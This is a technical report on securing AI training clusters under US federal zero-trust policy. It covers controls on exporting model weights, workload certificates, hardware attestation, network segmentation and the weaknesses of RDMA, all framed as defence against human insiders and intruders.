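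Some products for managing privileged access issue temporary passwords. OMB warns agencies not to treat these single-factor credentials as a general substitute for multi-factor authentication, but accepts the products as an important protection for powerful systems that are hard to modernise. Such systems may include older switches and storage controllers in a data centre.

A centre can require two people to copy model weights out of a cluster. An administrator names the file, the destination and the purpose, and a second person, logged in with their own hardware credential, approves or refuses the request. The gateway that releases the file should accept the approval only for that file and destination, since otherwise the administrator could substitute another file afterwards. M-22-09 does not require two-person approval. The SP 800-53 catalogue contains a control for it, called dual authorisation,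 but none of the standard baselines includes that control, so an agency has to decide to add it.

### What a malicious insider can still do

A researcher whose work requires reading the weights passes every check described so far, even if she intends to misuse them. Her identity is genuine, her laptop meets the security requirements and the rules permit her request. Phishing-resistant login doesn't stop her because she can use her own account. Narrow permissions limit her to the models she works on, and individual accounts make it harder for her to deny what she did.

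Separating an administrator's two accounts does little to stop a dishonest one, because she controls both. Temporary privileges shorten the time in which she can act and require her to give a reason that a colleague can check. Two-person approval is the strongest of these controls, because she has to deceive or recruit a second person. It weakens quickly if approvers face dozens of routine requests a day and stop reading them.

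Approval also works only if people cannot bypass it. A training job must read and write checkpoints without approval, so whoever wrote the job can add a line that copies them elsewhere. A storage administrator may be able to copy the weights directly from the disks, and whoever maintains the approval system may be able to change its rules. The centre therefore has to require approval on the route out of the cluster, close the other routes, and have different people run the storage and approval systems. Even then, two insiders acting together can take the weights, and the approval system will record the copy as legitimate.

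### How research clusters identify jobs now

Identity checks at login provide much less protection once a job enters the queue. According to *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, an external system that authenticated the user has no further role after that point. The job runs with the user's Linux permissions. If a user leaves the laboratory on day 20 of a run and the agency disables her central account, the job may continue until somebody cancels it.

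According to SchedMD, Slurm uses a program called MUNGE to identify users and hosts inside the cluster. The machines usually all share one secret key, so an intruder who gains full control of any one of them can read the key and pose as any user.

Other habits of research computing have similar effects. A team may run its data transfers from a shared account, so the records do not show which member moved a file. Researchers leave SSH keys with no expiry date in their home directories, where an intruder can copy them and use them a year later. Host-based trust allows logins between approved compute nodes without a password, so an intruder on one node can move to the others. These practices persist because they are convenient, for example when a job has to start on 500 machines without its owner logging in to each one.

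### How a job gets a short-lived certificate

The alternative is to give the job its own workload identity. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST guidance SP 800-207A, recommends that each service present a short-lived credential that others can verify cryptographically. Its example is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that gives each program a name and a signed document, usually a certificate, to prove it.

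SPIRE is a widely available program that issues these certificates. An operator first registers the job's name and the properties a process must have to receive that name. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a small program called the agent then starts on each node and proves to a central server which node it is on, for instance with a key in the node's security chip. A centre can also require attestation of the node's firmware. The server then gives the agent its own credential and the list of identities that may run on that node. The agent requests signed certificates for those identities from the server and keeps them ready.

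When the job starts, its process requests a certificate from the agent without using a password. The agent gets the process ID from the operating system, looks up properties such as the user account or the program's file path, and returns the matching certificate. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a built-in check that uses Slurm job information, so a certificate can belong to one job instead of to everything its owner runs. On a busy cluster, the centre would need to register each job automatically when the scheduler starts it and remove the entry when the job ends.

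To read training data, the job connects to the storage service and each side presents its certificate. The storage service checks the signature and the expiry date, confirms that the job holds the matching private key, and looks up whether a job of that name may read the data. Chandramouli and Butcher consider it ideal to repeat the check at every request, but too disruptive to response times. They instead accept a check at each new connection, and limit connections to the life of the certificate or to as little as 15 to 30 minutes.

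The agent fetches a replacement before each certificate expires. To stop a job, the centre deletes the registration. The agent then cannot get a new certificate, and the old one soon becomes useless, as does any stolen copy. OMB forbids agencies from making people change passwords on a schedule, because this leads them to choose weaker ones. Software does not have this problem, so a machine's credentials can change every hour.

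Chandramouli and Butcher wrote for cloud applications made of many small services, which resemble an inference system much more than a training run. They assume that a user's action triggers every request, but a training job may read data 40 days after its owner typed the command that started it. Certificates suit the job's traffic with storage and other services. On the compute fabric, RDMA connections may stay open for the whole run and do not use the web-style encryption that the NIST design relies on. A certificate can control which machines join the job, but it will not check each exchange of corrections.

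A SPIRE agent also depends on the integrity of the operating system beneath it. An intruder with full control of a node can obtain any identity that the node is entitled to use. This is still safer than sharing one key across the whole cluster, because the server sends each agent only its own node's entries. The advantage is smaller during a very large run, when every node has the same right to read the data. The scheduler can also become a weak point, because SPIRE allows a trusted program to fetch certificates on behalf of others, and the SPIFFE project warns that such a program can impersonate all of them.

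Supercomputer makers have begun to use the SPIFFE standard. HPE's *Enable Spire XName Validation Error*, a repair note for the company's Cray system software, shows a configuration that assigns SPIFFE identities to system services on each compute node, including the heartbeat that signals the node is running. It is easier to give certificates to these services than to researchers' jobs, which change daily.

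### The arithmetic of a 60-day run

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default certificate life of one hour. If each node renews one certificate an hour, a 60-day training run on 2,000 nodes with eight accelerators each requires 1,440 renewals per node, or 2.88 million across the cluster. The number of accelerators does not affect this total if the processes on each node share a certificate.

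By default, the agent renews a certificate halfway through its life, which doubles the figures to 2,880 renewals per node and 5.76 million in all. That averages only slightly more than one renewal a second.

Routine synchronisation is more demanding. According to SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE*, each agent contacts the server every five seconds to check which identities it may issue. With 2,000 nodes, that makes 400 checks a second, and each puts a relatively heavy load on the database behind the server. Even so, as an order-of-magnitude guide, SPIFFE suggests two servers with eight processor cores each for 5,000 agents and ten workloads, which a cluster with 16,000 accelerators can easily spare.

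An identity server outage of little more than half an hour could stop the job. When the server fails, nodes that have just renewed hold certificates good for an hour, but those that were about to renew have only 30 minutes left. The nodes work in step, so the first one that cannot open a connection it needs, perhaps to fetch more data, soon holds up the other 1,999. An outage longer than an hour leaves every node without a valid certificate. Each hour the job is stopped wastes 16,000 accelerator-hours, and if the job crashes, the centre also loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

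This can happen even to a service that meets ordinary standards of reliability. A service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for 86 minutes in 60 days, possibly all at once. The cause can be as simple as a wrong clock. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a guide to building a SPIRE system that survives the loss of a server, warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that every other machine rejects, with error messages that do not mention the time.

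### Failing open, failing closed and longer lifetimes

A system that fails closed refuses any request it cannot verify. It still rejects expired certificates during an outage, so an intruder gains no access from the failure. However, accelerators sit idle until the outage ends, and an attacker who wants only to disrupt the work can stop the whole cluster by disabling one service.

A system that fails open lets requests through when it cannot check them. Training continues, but a stolen certificate that expired last week may work again, and so may the certificate of a cancelled job. An intruder would then have a reason to cause an outage. A narrower exception would let running jobs keep their existing connections for a few hours while the system refuses new jobs and new connections. This protects most of the computing time at a smaller risk, although an intruder already inside one of those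 jobs would also keep access for those hours.

Longer certificate lifetimes avoid the choice in a short outage. SPIRE lets the operator set how long an outage certificates should outlast, with a minimum of 24 hours. SPIFFE adds a margin of 12 hours, so the certificates have to last at least 36. An agent would then renew every 12 hours, or 120 times per node over the run, and the identity service could be down for a day without stopping the job. But a stolen certificate could be used for 36 hours instead of one. The operator would also have to lengthen the life of the server's signing key, which is 24 hours by default, because a certificate is no longer useful once the key that signed it expires.

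A centre can also make an outage less likely. SPIFFE describes several servers that share one database, which removes the single server as a point of failure but leaves the database as one. It also describes a layered design in which local servers keep issuing certificates if the top one fails. The guide from SPIFFE instead uses two servers that share nothing, and each node uses whichever one answers. This design keeps the one-hour lifetime but requires more software on each node and two lists of approved machines. A node missing from one list loses the protection without any obvious sign. The guide explains how to build the system but does not report a trial on a cluster of thousands of nodes.

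For a long training run, two independent servers and certificates that last several hours seem better than failing open. Permission to read ordinary training data could last a day, while permission to export weights could last minutes and always fail closed, since delaying an export does little harm. The job's software can also save a checkpoint before its certificate expires, so that an outage delays the job without losing finished work.

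The administrators who repair the identity service must be able to log in without it. OMB expects agencies to keep exceptional procedures for emergencies, and a centre might keep a few hardware keys in a safe for accounts that work independently of the central system. Anyone who gets one of these keys bypasses most of the controls on administrators, so opening the safe should also require two people.

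## Checking the state of servers, firmware and accelerators

An intruder who controls a node can obtain its certificates, so an agency needs evidence about the machine as well as the job. It needs to know whether the machine belongs there, what software it is running and whether anyone has altered it. Federal policy calls for an inventory and monitoring software, which suit office computers better than compute nodes. Attestation can supply stronger evidence, but the device goals in M-22-09 do not mention it.

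### Inventory and endpoint detection

OMB requires civilian agencies to build a reliable inventory of their devices through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a CISA programme that helps agencies find and monitor their equipment. Agencies must also deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools that meet CISA's technical requirements, and prepare to share the tools' reports with CISA. An EDR agent on each computer records events such as programs starting and files changing, looks for signs of attack, and can stop a program or cut the computer off from the network.

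The Defense Department's programme goes further. NSA's target activities include refusing unknown devices by default and requiring each device to pass a health check before it joins the network ("comply-to-connect"). Both measures suit a cluster fairly well, because data centre operators install machines in planned batches and know what they bought.

AI servers are harder to inventory than laptops. An agency can list a laptop as one item, but an AI server may contain eight accelerators, several network cards and a management controller, each with its own firmware (the low-level software stored on a device). If the agency records only the server, it will not notice that somebody has swapped an accelerator.

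NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which adapts the SP 800-53 controls to supercomputers, warns that inventory scans by office tools outside the cluster may slow the cluster down and return wrong results. It suggests checking the hardware over a separate management connection or while nodes are idle. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) tailors 60 controls and covers machines that train AI models. It is guidance, like the AI overlays that NIST has proposed.

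### Why office detection agents fit compute nodes badly

An EDR agent takes processor time from other programs, which can slow a whole training job because every node waits for the slowest. Snyder, Roe and KN explain in *Detecting operating system noise with detect-detour* that background activity interrupts different processes at different times, so the harm grows with the size of the job. In one of their test runs, with 128 processes, most of the interruptions they detected lasted just over a millisecond, but a memory-housekeeping program took over one processor for 0.59 seconds. These interruptions came from ordinary system tasks, but a security agent can interrupt a job in the same way.

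If an agent delays each node in one step in 1,000, and the delays are independent, the chance that all 2,000 nodes get through a step undelayed is 0.999^2,000, or about 14 per cent. The job therefore waits for at least one node in roughly 86 per cent of its steps. A delay of a millisecond matters little in a step that lasts several seconds, but it slows the job considerably if the nodes synchronise every few milliseconds.

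*DenyRoot* (Holanda Rusu, 2026), a presentation from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, describes how Linux's standard audit program can interfere with computing jobs. The kernel checks every request from a program against a list of rules. If the audit buffer fills up, the kernel pauses the program until there is room. Sending the audit records over the network can also interfere with the job's own messages. In preliminary tests, monitoring these requests reduced performance by up to 11 per cent.

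The centre's alternative acts only when a program tries to change the user it runs as, for example to become the administrator. Holanda Rusu reports an overhead below 0.25 per cent. However, the tests with real scientific software used no more than eight nodes, so the effect on a job using thousands of nodes is uncertain. The tool also does not protect against an attacker who can run code inside the kernel.

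An agent that runs under the node's operating system can detect a program sending work to an accelerator, but it generally cannot inspect the accelerator's memory or the management controller's firmware. *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* (2021) describes a common trade-off in which centres guard the login nodes but only lightly monitor the compute nodes behind them. An intruder who gets past the login nodes then faces little risk of detection.

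OMB says that some specialised systems, such as mainframes, may have no compatible EDR tool and may need other zero-trust protections. It does not mention compute nodes, so an agency would have to argue for treating them the same way. NIST's draft lets centres tailor malware protection if it harms performance, and suggests that scanning one of many identical nodes for vulnerabilities may be enough. Scanning a single node works only if the nodes are identical, which attestation can help to establish. A centre could sensibly run full agents on the login and management machines, and combine a narrow monitor with attestation on the compute nodes.

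### How attestation works

Attestation starts from a hardware root of trust, a chip or permanent code that ordinary software cannot change. It relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software.

1. When the server powers on, the root of trust measures the first piece of firmware, which means that it computes the firmware's hash before letting it run.
2. That firmware measures the next stage of start-up and hands over control. The process repeats until the operating system is running.
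3. A security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps the results. Software cannot simply overwrite them. The chip combines each new measurement *m* with the value *R* that it already holds: *R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two inputs. Malicious software that has already affected the value cannot restore the one that a clean start would have produced.
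4. A separate service, the verifier, sends the server a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs its stored values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip. An attacker cannot reuse an old, healthy answer because it would contain the wrong number.
6. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, the signature and the number. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the results that approved software should produce.
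7. The policy decision point uses the outcome to allow or refuse access. An identity service such as SPIRE could, for instance, withhold the node's certificates until the check succeeds.

Many servers also use secure boot, in which the server checks each stage's signature and starts that stage only if the signature is valid. Attestation lets another machine identify exactly what started, including an approved program in an outdated version.

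### Accelerators and network cards

A server's TPM does not normally measure all the firmware inside its accelerators, so those devices have to supply their own evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 accelerator does this. Each chip leaves the factory with a unique secret key. At start-up, the chip verifies its firmware and combines the secret key with firmware measurements to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports.

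An accelerator's attestation report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the firmware and driver versions. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the accelerator to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then downloads signed reference values and compares them with the measurements in the report. The check fails if any value does not match.

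Independent researchers have tested only part of this system. Gu and colleagues captured certificates and reports from real hardware, so their account does not depend on NVIDIA's description alone. But much of the firmware is secret, and they relied on a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer for the order in which the chip's security processors start. Their attack experiments concentrated on traffic between the main processor and the accelerator, not on forging reports. They found that some command information travelled unencrypted and that the host could still read 1,042 fields in the accelerator's control registers. Their equipment supported only one accelerator at a time in protected mode, so the results do not cover a full eight-accelerator node.

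*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of accelerators that also encrypts the links between them. The verifier checks signed evidence from both the processor and the accelerator before the accelerator releases its session keys. The paper is a performance study and assumes that these protections work.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an accelerator's report does not show where the machine is. A centre therefore has to match each report to a device in its inventory, or it could accept a report from a genuine accelerator in another building as coming from one in its rack. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer's keys. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for protected execution is still inconsistent across makes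 of accelerator, which is a further difficulty for centres that use several.

Network cards should receive the same scrutiny, because RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system and malicious firmware on a card could copy it without leaving a trace in the operating system. Some cards can sign their own measurements using the Security Protocol and Data Model, an open standard that the H100 also uses to set up encrypted sessions. If a card cannot do this, the centre must rely on the version number the card reports, which altered firmware could falsify.

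### The management controller

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, install firmware and view its screen. It works even when the operating system is down. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) notes that BMC firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove an intruder from the BMC.

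Attackers use this route. In March 2025 the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software that let an attacker bypass the login remotely. In June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First* (2025). Agencies had until 16 July, three weeks after the listing, to apply the vendor's remedy or stop using the product if none was available, according to the federal database entry, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

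NVIDIA's security team also found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in modern data centres, and built nine working exploits. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists affected products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and several other suppliers. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, the same research found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. A well-run AI cluster would keep its BMCs off the internet, but that does not protect them from an intruder already on a compute node.

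The conference slides for runZero's *Lights Out* research describe hardware connections that let a program with full control of a server read and write the memory of its baseboard management controller (BMC) without an account. Several common BMC chips have these connections enabled by default, although firmware can disable them. An intruder could use one to move from a compute node into its BMC and remain there after the centre wipes the node. Centres should disable these connections and check the BMC's firmware separately, because the server's own start-up measurements may not include it.

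### Where attestation breaks

A valid signature shows who released a piece of firmware, but the firmware may still be vulnerable. Before January 2026, a Supermicro BMC running the latest firmware would accept an older official version, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026). An attacker could therefore have reinstalled firmware with known flaws without forging a signature.

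The signature check was also flawed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, recounts how Binarly's researchers bypassed it and then bypassed the fix, so Supermicro needed three rounds of patches over more than a year. The researchers' altered firmware ran on one model whether or not its hardware root of trust was enabled. Ivanov concludes that the January patches block both the altered firmware and rollbacks to older versions. However, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on that model an intruder with full control of the BMC might still be able to bypass the new checks.

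Reference values are difficult to maintain across a large cluster. If each of 2,000 nodes has one set of system firmware, one BMC, eight accelerators and eight network cards, the centre must track 36,000 installed copies of firmware. When a supplier releases an update without its reference values, the verifier must either reject healthy machines or admit machines it cannot check. During a gradual update, the verifier has to accept both versions, so the centre needs to set a date after which it rejects the old one. A cluster with no internet connection also needs local copies of the reference values and the lists of revoked certificates, and these copies can become out of date.

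Long jobs delay updates further. A 60-day run would outlast the three-week deadline that CISA set for the MegaRAC flaw. Operators can install some BMC updates while the server is running, but new accelerator firmware usually requires interrupting the job. NIST's draft says that jobs may run past an agency's patch deadline and that such jobs need special handling. It adds that centres can rarely afford a test system as large as the real one, so a fault may appear only after an update has reached thousands of machines.

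Attestation can detect changes made to a server's measured firmware in transit, because the measurements will not match the reference values. It cannot detect malicious code that an intruder inserted at the manufacturer before the manufacturer signed the firmware and published those values. SolarWinds' customers faced the same problem, because the tainted updates came from SolarWinds itself. Attestation could also miss an added chip that nothing measures. Some manufacturers provide a signed list of a server's components, which helps to reveal swapped parts, but the buyer must still trust the manufacturer.

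Start-up measurements do not show what happens afterwards. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running kernel on day 10, the TPM can still report the same healthy measurements on day 50. Linux can keep measuring programs as they start, but researchers compile their own programs, which have no reference values to compare against. In its draft, NIST accepts that a list of permitted software may be impractical on such a machine, and limits its integrity control to system software and firmware.

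### Replacing a node on day 23

If one server fails on day 23 of a 60-day run on 2,000 nodes, the job restarts from its last checkpoint, with the failed server replaced by a spare that the centre has already checked. If another project used the spare earlier, the centre should have cleared that project's data from its accelerators, as NIST's draft advises. Staff delete the failed server from the identity service and erase its drives before it leaves the building.

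When a technician installs a replacement server, the network at first allows it to connect only to the machines that set up and check new servers. Staff compare the serial numbers of the server, its accelerators and its network cards with the purchase record and the manufacturer's component list.

Operators secure the baseboard management controller (BMC) before they start the operating system, because a compromised controller could interfere with every later step. They install approved firmware, replace the factory password and disable the connections that would let the server write to the controller's memory. If the BMC can sign its own measurements, they check those too.

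The server then starts from the centre's standard system image. The verifier sends fresh random numbers to the TPM, the network cards and all eight accelerators. The TPM, the cards and seven accelerators return the expected measurements, but the eighth accelerator has older firmware with a known flaw, perhaps because it spent months in a warehouse. The centre refuses to admit the server, even though the accelerator's signature is genuine. Staff update the accelerator's firmware, restart the server and repeat every check with new random numbers.

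This time everything matches. The identity service registers the node, the network connects it to the cluster, and the scheduler adds it to the pool of spares. The inventory records the node's firmware versions and the time of the check.

A pool of checked spare servers also makes staff less likely to skip the check. If the centre had no spare and admission took 40 minutes, the other 1,999 nodes would lose about 10,700 accelerator-hours, and staff would be tempted to connect the new server unchecked. Spares also help keep the evidence of each node's state recent. Restarting a job from a checkpoint does not reboot its machines, but the centre can use the interruption to swap some of them for spares. With one interruption a day and 50 spares, it could update, reboot and recheck all 2,000 nodes in 40 days.

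## Dividing and encrypting the network without slowing the cluster

A server that has passed its admission checks still needs limits on what it can reach, because an intruder may take it over later. Federal policy therefore requires agencies to encrypt their network traffic and divide their networks into isolated parts. Both requirements are fairly easy to meet at an AI cluster's login nodes, gateways and management machines. They are much harder to meet on the compute fabric, because its traffic bypasses the software that normally checks it and moves too fast for encryption on a server's main processors to be practical.

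### What M-22-09 requires of the network

The first goal with a deadline is to encrypt DNS lookups, because anyone who can watch an unencrypted lookup learns which service the machine is about to contact. OMB requires agencies to encrypt lookups wherever their systems support it, including those that an agency's own DNS servers forward to other servers. The agency can still log lookups at its own servers, and its zero-trust plan should list the systems that cannot encrypt them.

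The second goal of M-22-09 is to require HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, for web and API traffic inside the agency. Earlier federal rules required it only for services that people could reach from the internet. On an AI cluster, the requirement covers traffic to object storage, the Kubernetes scheduler and the web consoles of management controllers, which all commonly use HTTP. An operator who decrypts users' queries at the inference gateway and forwards them to the model servers as unencrypted HTTP does not meet the requirement.

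OMB also warns agencies against inspection devices that hold a key able to decrypt traffic across the whole agency, because even a brief compromise of that key would defeat the encryption. It considers deep inspection more suitable for systems that guard sensitive data and have a few predictable clients. A store of model weights fits that description well.

Neither goal with a deadline applies to RDMA, which moves data without DNS or HTTP. OMB's explanation of "application program interface (API) traffic" deals only with HTTP, so that phrase doesn't bring RDMA in. The fabric does fall under OMB's instruction to encrypt all traffic as soon as practicable, which sets no deadline and which OMB bases on Executive Order 14028. The second tenet of Rose and colleagues, that every connection deserves the same protection wherever it starts, also applies, but it is only guidance.

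The SP 800-53 catalogue also lists encryption of data in transmission among the controls for moderate and high systems, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party copy. An agency that rates its cluster moderate therefore has to encrypt the fabric or justify an exception. NIST gives grounds for an exception in the 2025 draft of its supercomputer overlay, where it accepts that encrypting internal connections may not be practical yet and suggests private networks with no route to the outside instead. The overlay is advisory, so the official who authorises the system still has to accept the risk.

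M-22-09 also required each agency to send OMB a plan for isolating its applications and environments from one another. Agencies can rely mainly on identity checks, put gateways in front of small groups of resources, divide the network itself, or combine these methods. Whichever they choose, they must move away from an internal network that gives users access to many unrelated applications.

Alongside isolation, OMB required each agency to choose at least one moderate-impact system that required a login and was closed to the internet, and make it fully usable over the public internet within a year, by January 2023. The agency first had to add monitoring, an enforced access policy and protection against denial-of-service attacks. OMB wanted agencies to find the obstacles early, and suggested practising on a low-impact system. An agency could choose any qualifying system, so it did not have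 to expose an AI cluster. A web portal for submitting jobs might be a reasonable candidate, but people do not log in to the compute fabric, and connecting it to the internet would serve no purpose.

### Microsegmentation in four phases

The main federal guide to dividing a network into small zones is CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), which is advisory. On a traditional network, all the servers in a data centre may share one segment, so an intruder on any office computer can try to attack each of them. Microsegmentation lets each server communicate only with the servers it needs for its work. Its rules can depend on the user's identity and the device's condition as well as network addresses.

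CISA recommends working through the network one part at a time, in four phases:

1. The agency chooses which resources to segment. It may start with easy ones to gain experience and move on to high-value assets later.
2. It identifies everything that those resources depend on and everything that depends on them, partly by recording existing connections.
3. It decides on the rules. Small segments give an intruder less room to move, but they take more work to build and maintain. Large segments are easier to run but need more monitoring.
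4. It tests the rules and then enforces them. In a permissive mode, the system reports connections that break the rules without blocking them, which reveals any dependencies the agency missed.

CISA describes an agency that ran most of its systems in its own buildings. The agency first separated broad environments, such as users and servers, and then chose an easy candidate for finer rules. It left the new rules in permissive mode while it corrected them, and a pilot group of users checked that each system still worked.

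Suppose a team follows these phases for a cluster's file servers. It records a month of traffic and finds connections from compute nodes, data transfer nodes and a backup system, so it writes a rule to allow each. A standby management server also contacts the file servers, but only when the main management server fails, which did not happen that month. Once enforced, the three rules would block the standby server when it takes over. The team should therefore trigger failures and checkpoint restores while the rules are still in permissive mode.

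Rules for individual machines quickly become unmanageable as a cluster grows, because 2,000 nodes form 1,999,000 possible pairs. A single rule that nodes may communicate only with others assigned to the same job is far more practical, provided the scheduler updates the list of nodes whenever a job starts or ends.

### Zones for an AI cluster

Guo and colleagues describe four zones for supercomputers (access, management, computing and data storage), which are a sensible first division. They also "highly recommend" several physical networks. One carries administrators' traffic and connects to the baseboard management controllers. A second, high-performance network joins the compute nodes and storage. Others have narrower uses, such as letting users log in to compute nodes. Each network has its own private addresses and connects only the machines that need it. If one fails, administrators can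 use another to find the fault.

The following rules are one way to apply the zones to an AI cluster.

| Connection | What to allow | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to access zone | Researchers' logins, data transfers and model queries | A separate gateway for each |
| Access to management | Job submissions, and administrators after a further login | Scheduler interface and management bastion |
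| Management to computing | Job starts, software installation and monitoring | Management network |
| Computing to storage | Reads and writes that the job's identity permits | Storage servers |
| Computing to computing | Traffic between nodes of the same job | Fabric switches and network cards |
| Computing to internet | Nothing by default | Cluster border |

Separate physical networks do not protect the connection between computing and storage, because both zones use the same fast network. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system could also forge packets on that network. They add that centres generally cannot separate administrators' rights over the storage from their rights over the machines it serves. The storage servers therefore need to check each job's identity themselves, for instance with the short-lived certificates that SPIRE issues.

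A firewall that inspects every packet can slow large transfers from outside. NIST's draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic and leaving the original alone. This preserves the speed, but harmful data may arrive before the inspection system recognises an attack. The centre can also cap outbound bandwidth at the border to slow the theft of model weights.

### Power and cooling as a further zone

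Guo and colleagues count attacks on power, cooling and water among the threats to a supercomputer, but their four zones do not include the building's control systems. An intruder who stops the coolant pumps can halt a training run without breaking into any of the cluster's computers, so centres should treat these controls as a fifth zone.

Industrial controllers often cannot run security software and may have few protections of their own, so CISA expects agencies to rely on network devices to guard them. It gives the example of separating industrial equipment from ordinary computing and permitting only the traffic each needs.

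An AI cluster needs little of this traffic. The cooling system needs temperature and power readings from the cluster, and the cluster needs alarms so it can save a checkpoint before shutting down. A gateway can pass these messages and block everything else. No compute node or researcher should be able to connect to a pump controller. Building engineers and the manufacturer's remote technicians should connect through their own bastion, with individual accounts that work only during the repair.

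Some operators may also want the scheduler and the power system to exchange commands, for example to reduce consumption when electricity is short. The gateway can restrict these commands to a safe range, so an intruder who controls the scheduler cannot switch off the supply.

NIST's draft allows centres to omit emergency power for compute nodes, depending on their mission, because an interrupted job can restart without affecting its results. That reasoning applies better to occasional power cuts than to cuts that an attacker can cause every few hours.

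### Why the fabric resists per-connection checks

With an ordinary network connection, the operating system handles incoming packets before a program sees them, so a firewall on the server can discard those that break a rule. RDMA removes that step:

1. A program registers an area of memory with its server's network card, which assigns the area a key.
2. Two programs on different servers exchange memory addresses and keys, and their cards set up a connection.
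3. To write to the other server's memory, the first card sends packets carrying the connection number, a sequence number, the memory address and the key.
4. The receiving card checks these details and puts the data straight into memory. Neither the operating system nor the main processor takes part.

*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) reports that RDMA, which began in supercomputers, now accounts for up to 70 per cent of network traffic in the cloud, where unrelated customers share equipment. RoCE v2, the common version for Ethernet, does not directly support encryption, so an eavesdropper can read both the data and the details that the receiving network card checks.

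A centre can still check identities at step 2, before the programs connect, but the connection may then stay open for a 60-day run. NIST's draft notes that re-authentication would disrupt running jobs, and that centres often set the re-authentication interval to infinity. The draft also lets centres classify the connections between a job's nodes as authorised internal connections. Any later check has to happen in the network cards or switches.

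### Published attacks on RDMA

The keys from step 1 offer weak protection. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) explains that they are not secret, and that many storage systems use a few large memory areas, which makes the keys easier to guess. An attacker who guesses both a key and an address can read or overwrite everything in that area. The paper identifies the weakness in the hardware's design but leaves building working attacks to later research.

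*NeVerMore* (2022) demonstrated attacks on a protocol that servers use to reach storage drives over a network. The researchers inserted forged packets into other programs' RDMA connections. They analysed network hardware for both RoCE and InfiniBand, whereas an earlier tool, ReDMArk, had worked only on RoCE. Because the flaws are in RDMA itself, the same methods can affect other programs that use it, which could include training jobs.

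The researchers also list traffic protected by IPsec, a standard for encrypting network packets, among the targets of their tool. Encryption in a network card protects data after it leaves the server. If a malicious program on that server can get the card to send a forged packet, the card will encrypt it like any other, and the receiver will accept it as genuine. Operators therefore still need to keep different users' programs apart when traffic is encrypted.

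### Partitions and data-processing units

The simplest way to separate users is to divide the fabric into partitions. On InfiniBand, control software called the subnet manager gives each partition a number, and network cards discard packets from partitions they do not belong to. Switches can make the same check, which is safer if an intruder controls a server. Ethernet has similar methods. The check is fast because the hardware only compares numbers, but it does not identify the program or user that sent a packet. Within a partition, all nodes can still reach each other.

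Giving each tenant its own partition limits the damage from a breach to that tenant's machines. A tenant is a customer, agency or project whose data the others should not see. But fixed partitions waste capacity. If a centre divides 2,000 nodes into four partitions of 500, a job that needs 600 nodes cannot run even when 1,000 are idle. The scheduler can avoid this by creating a partition for each job, but it then needs the power to reconfigure the fabric, which makes it a more valuable target. Storage is another weak point, because the file servers usually have to belong to every partition.

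A data-processing unit (DPU) can enforce more detailed rules. It is a network card with its own processors, which can run an operating system separate from the server's. When a job opens a connection, software on the DPU checks the job's identity against the centre's policy, then sets a simple rule that the card's hardware applies to each packet. If the centre has blocked the server from administering the DPU, an intruder with full control of the server would still have to break into the DPU to change the rule.

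Heer and colleagues say that access to cache and memory on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 DPU restricts what programmable processing can do to data in transit, and that the card's built-in decompression unit cannot keep up with the network. A DPU can probably apply simple rules at full speed, but it probably cannot examine the contents of every message. Each card also adds firmware that the centre must attest and update, and a cluster of 2,000 nodes with eight cards per node would have 16,000 cards.

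### What encryption costs

A modern AI server may have eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, one for each accelerator. Together they carry 3.2 terabits, or 400 gigabytes, per second in each direction. If each processor core can encrypt or decrypt an assumed 5 gigabytes per second, a server running at full speed both ways needs 80 cores to encrypt what it sends and another 80 to decrypt what it receives. At twice the assumed rate, it would still need 80 cores in total.

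These cores could make up much or all of a server's main processing power. The data would also have to pass through the processor, whereas RDMA can move it directly between the accelerator and the network card, so software encryption would remove much of RDMA's advantage even in a server with plenty of spare cores.

Network cards can do the encryption instead. Heer and colleagues built an experimental RDMA card from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and made it encrypt data with AES as the data passes through. They tested the design in a cluster with 100-gigabit links. They report that the card's speed and delay are comparable to those of commercial cards, and that the encryption runs at the full rate of the link.

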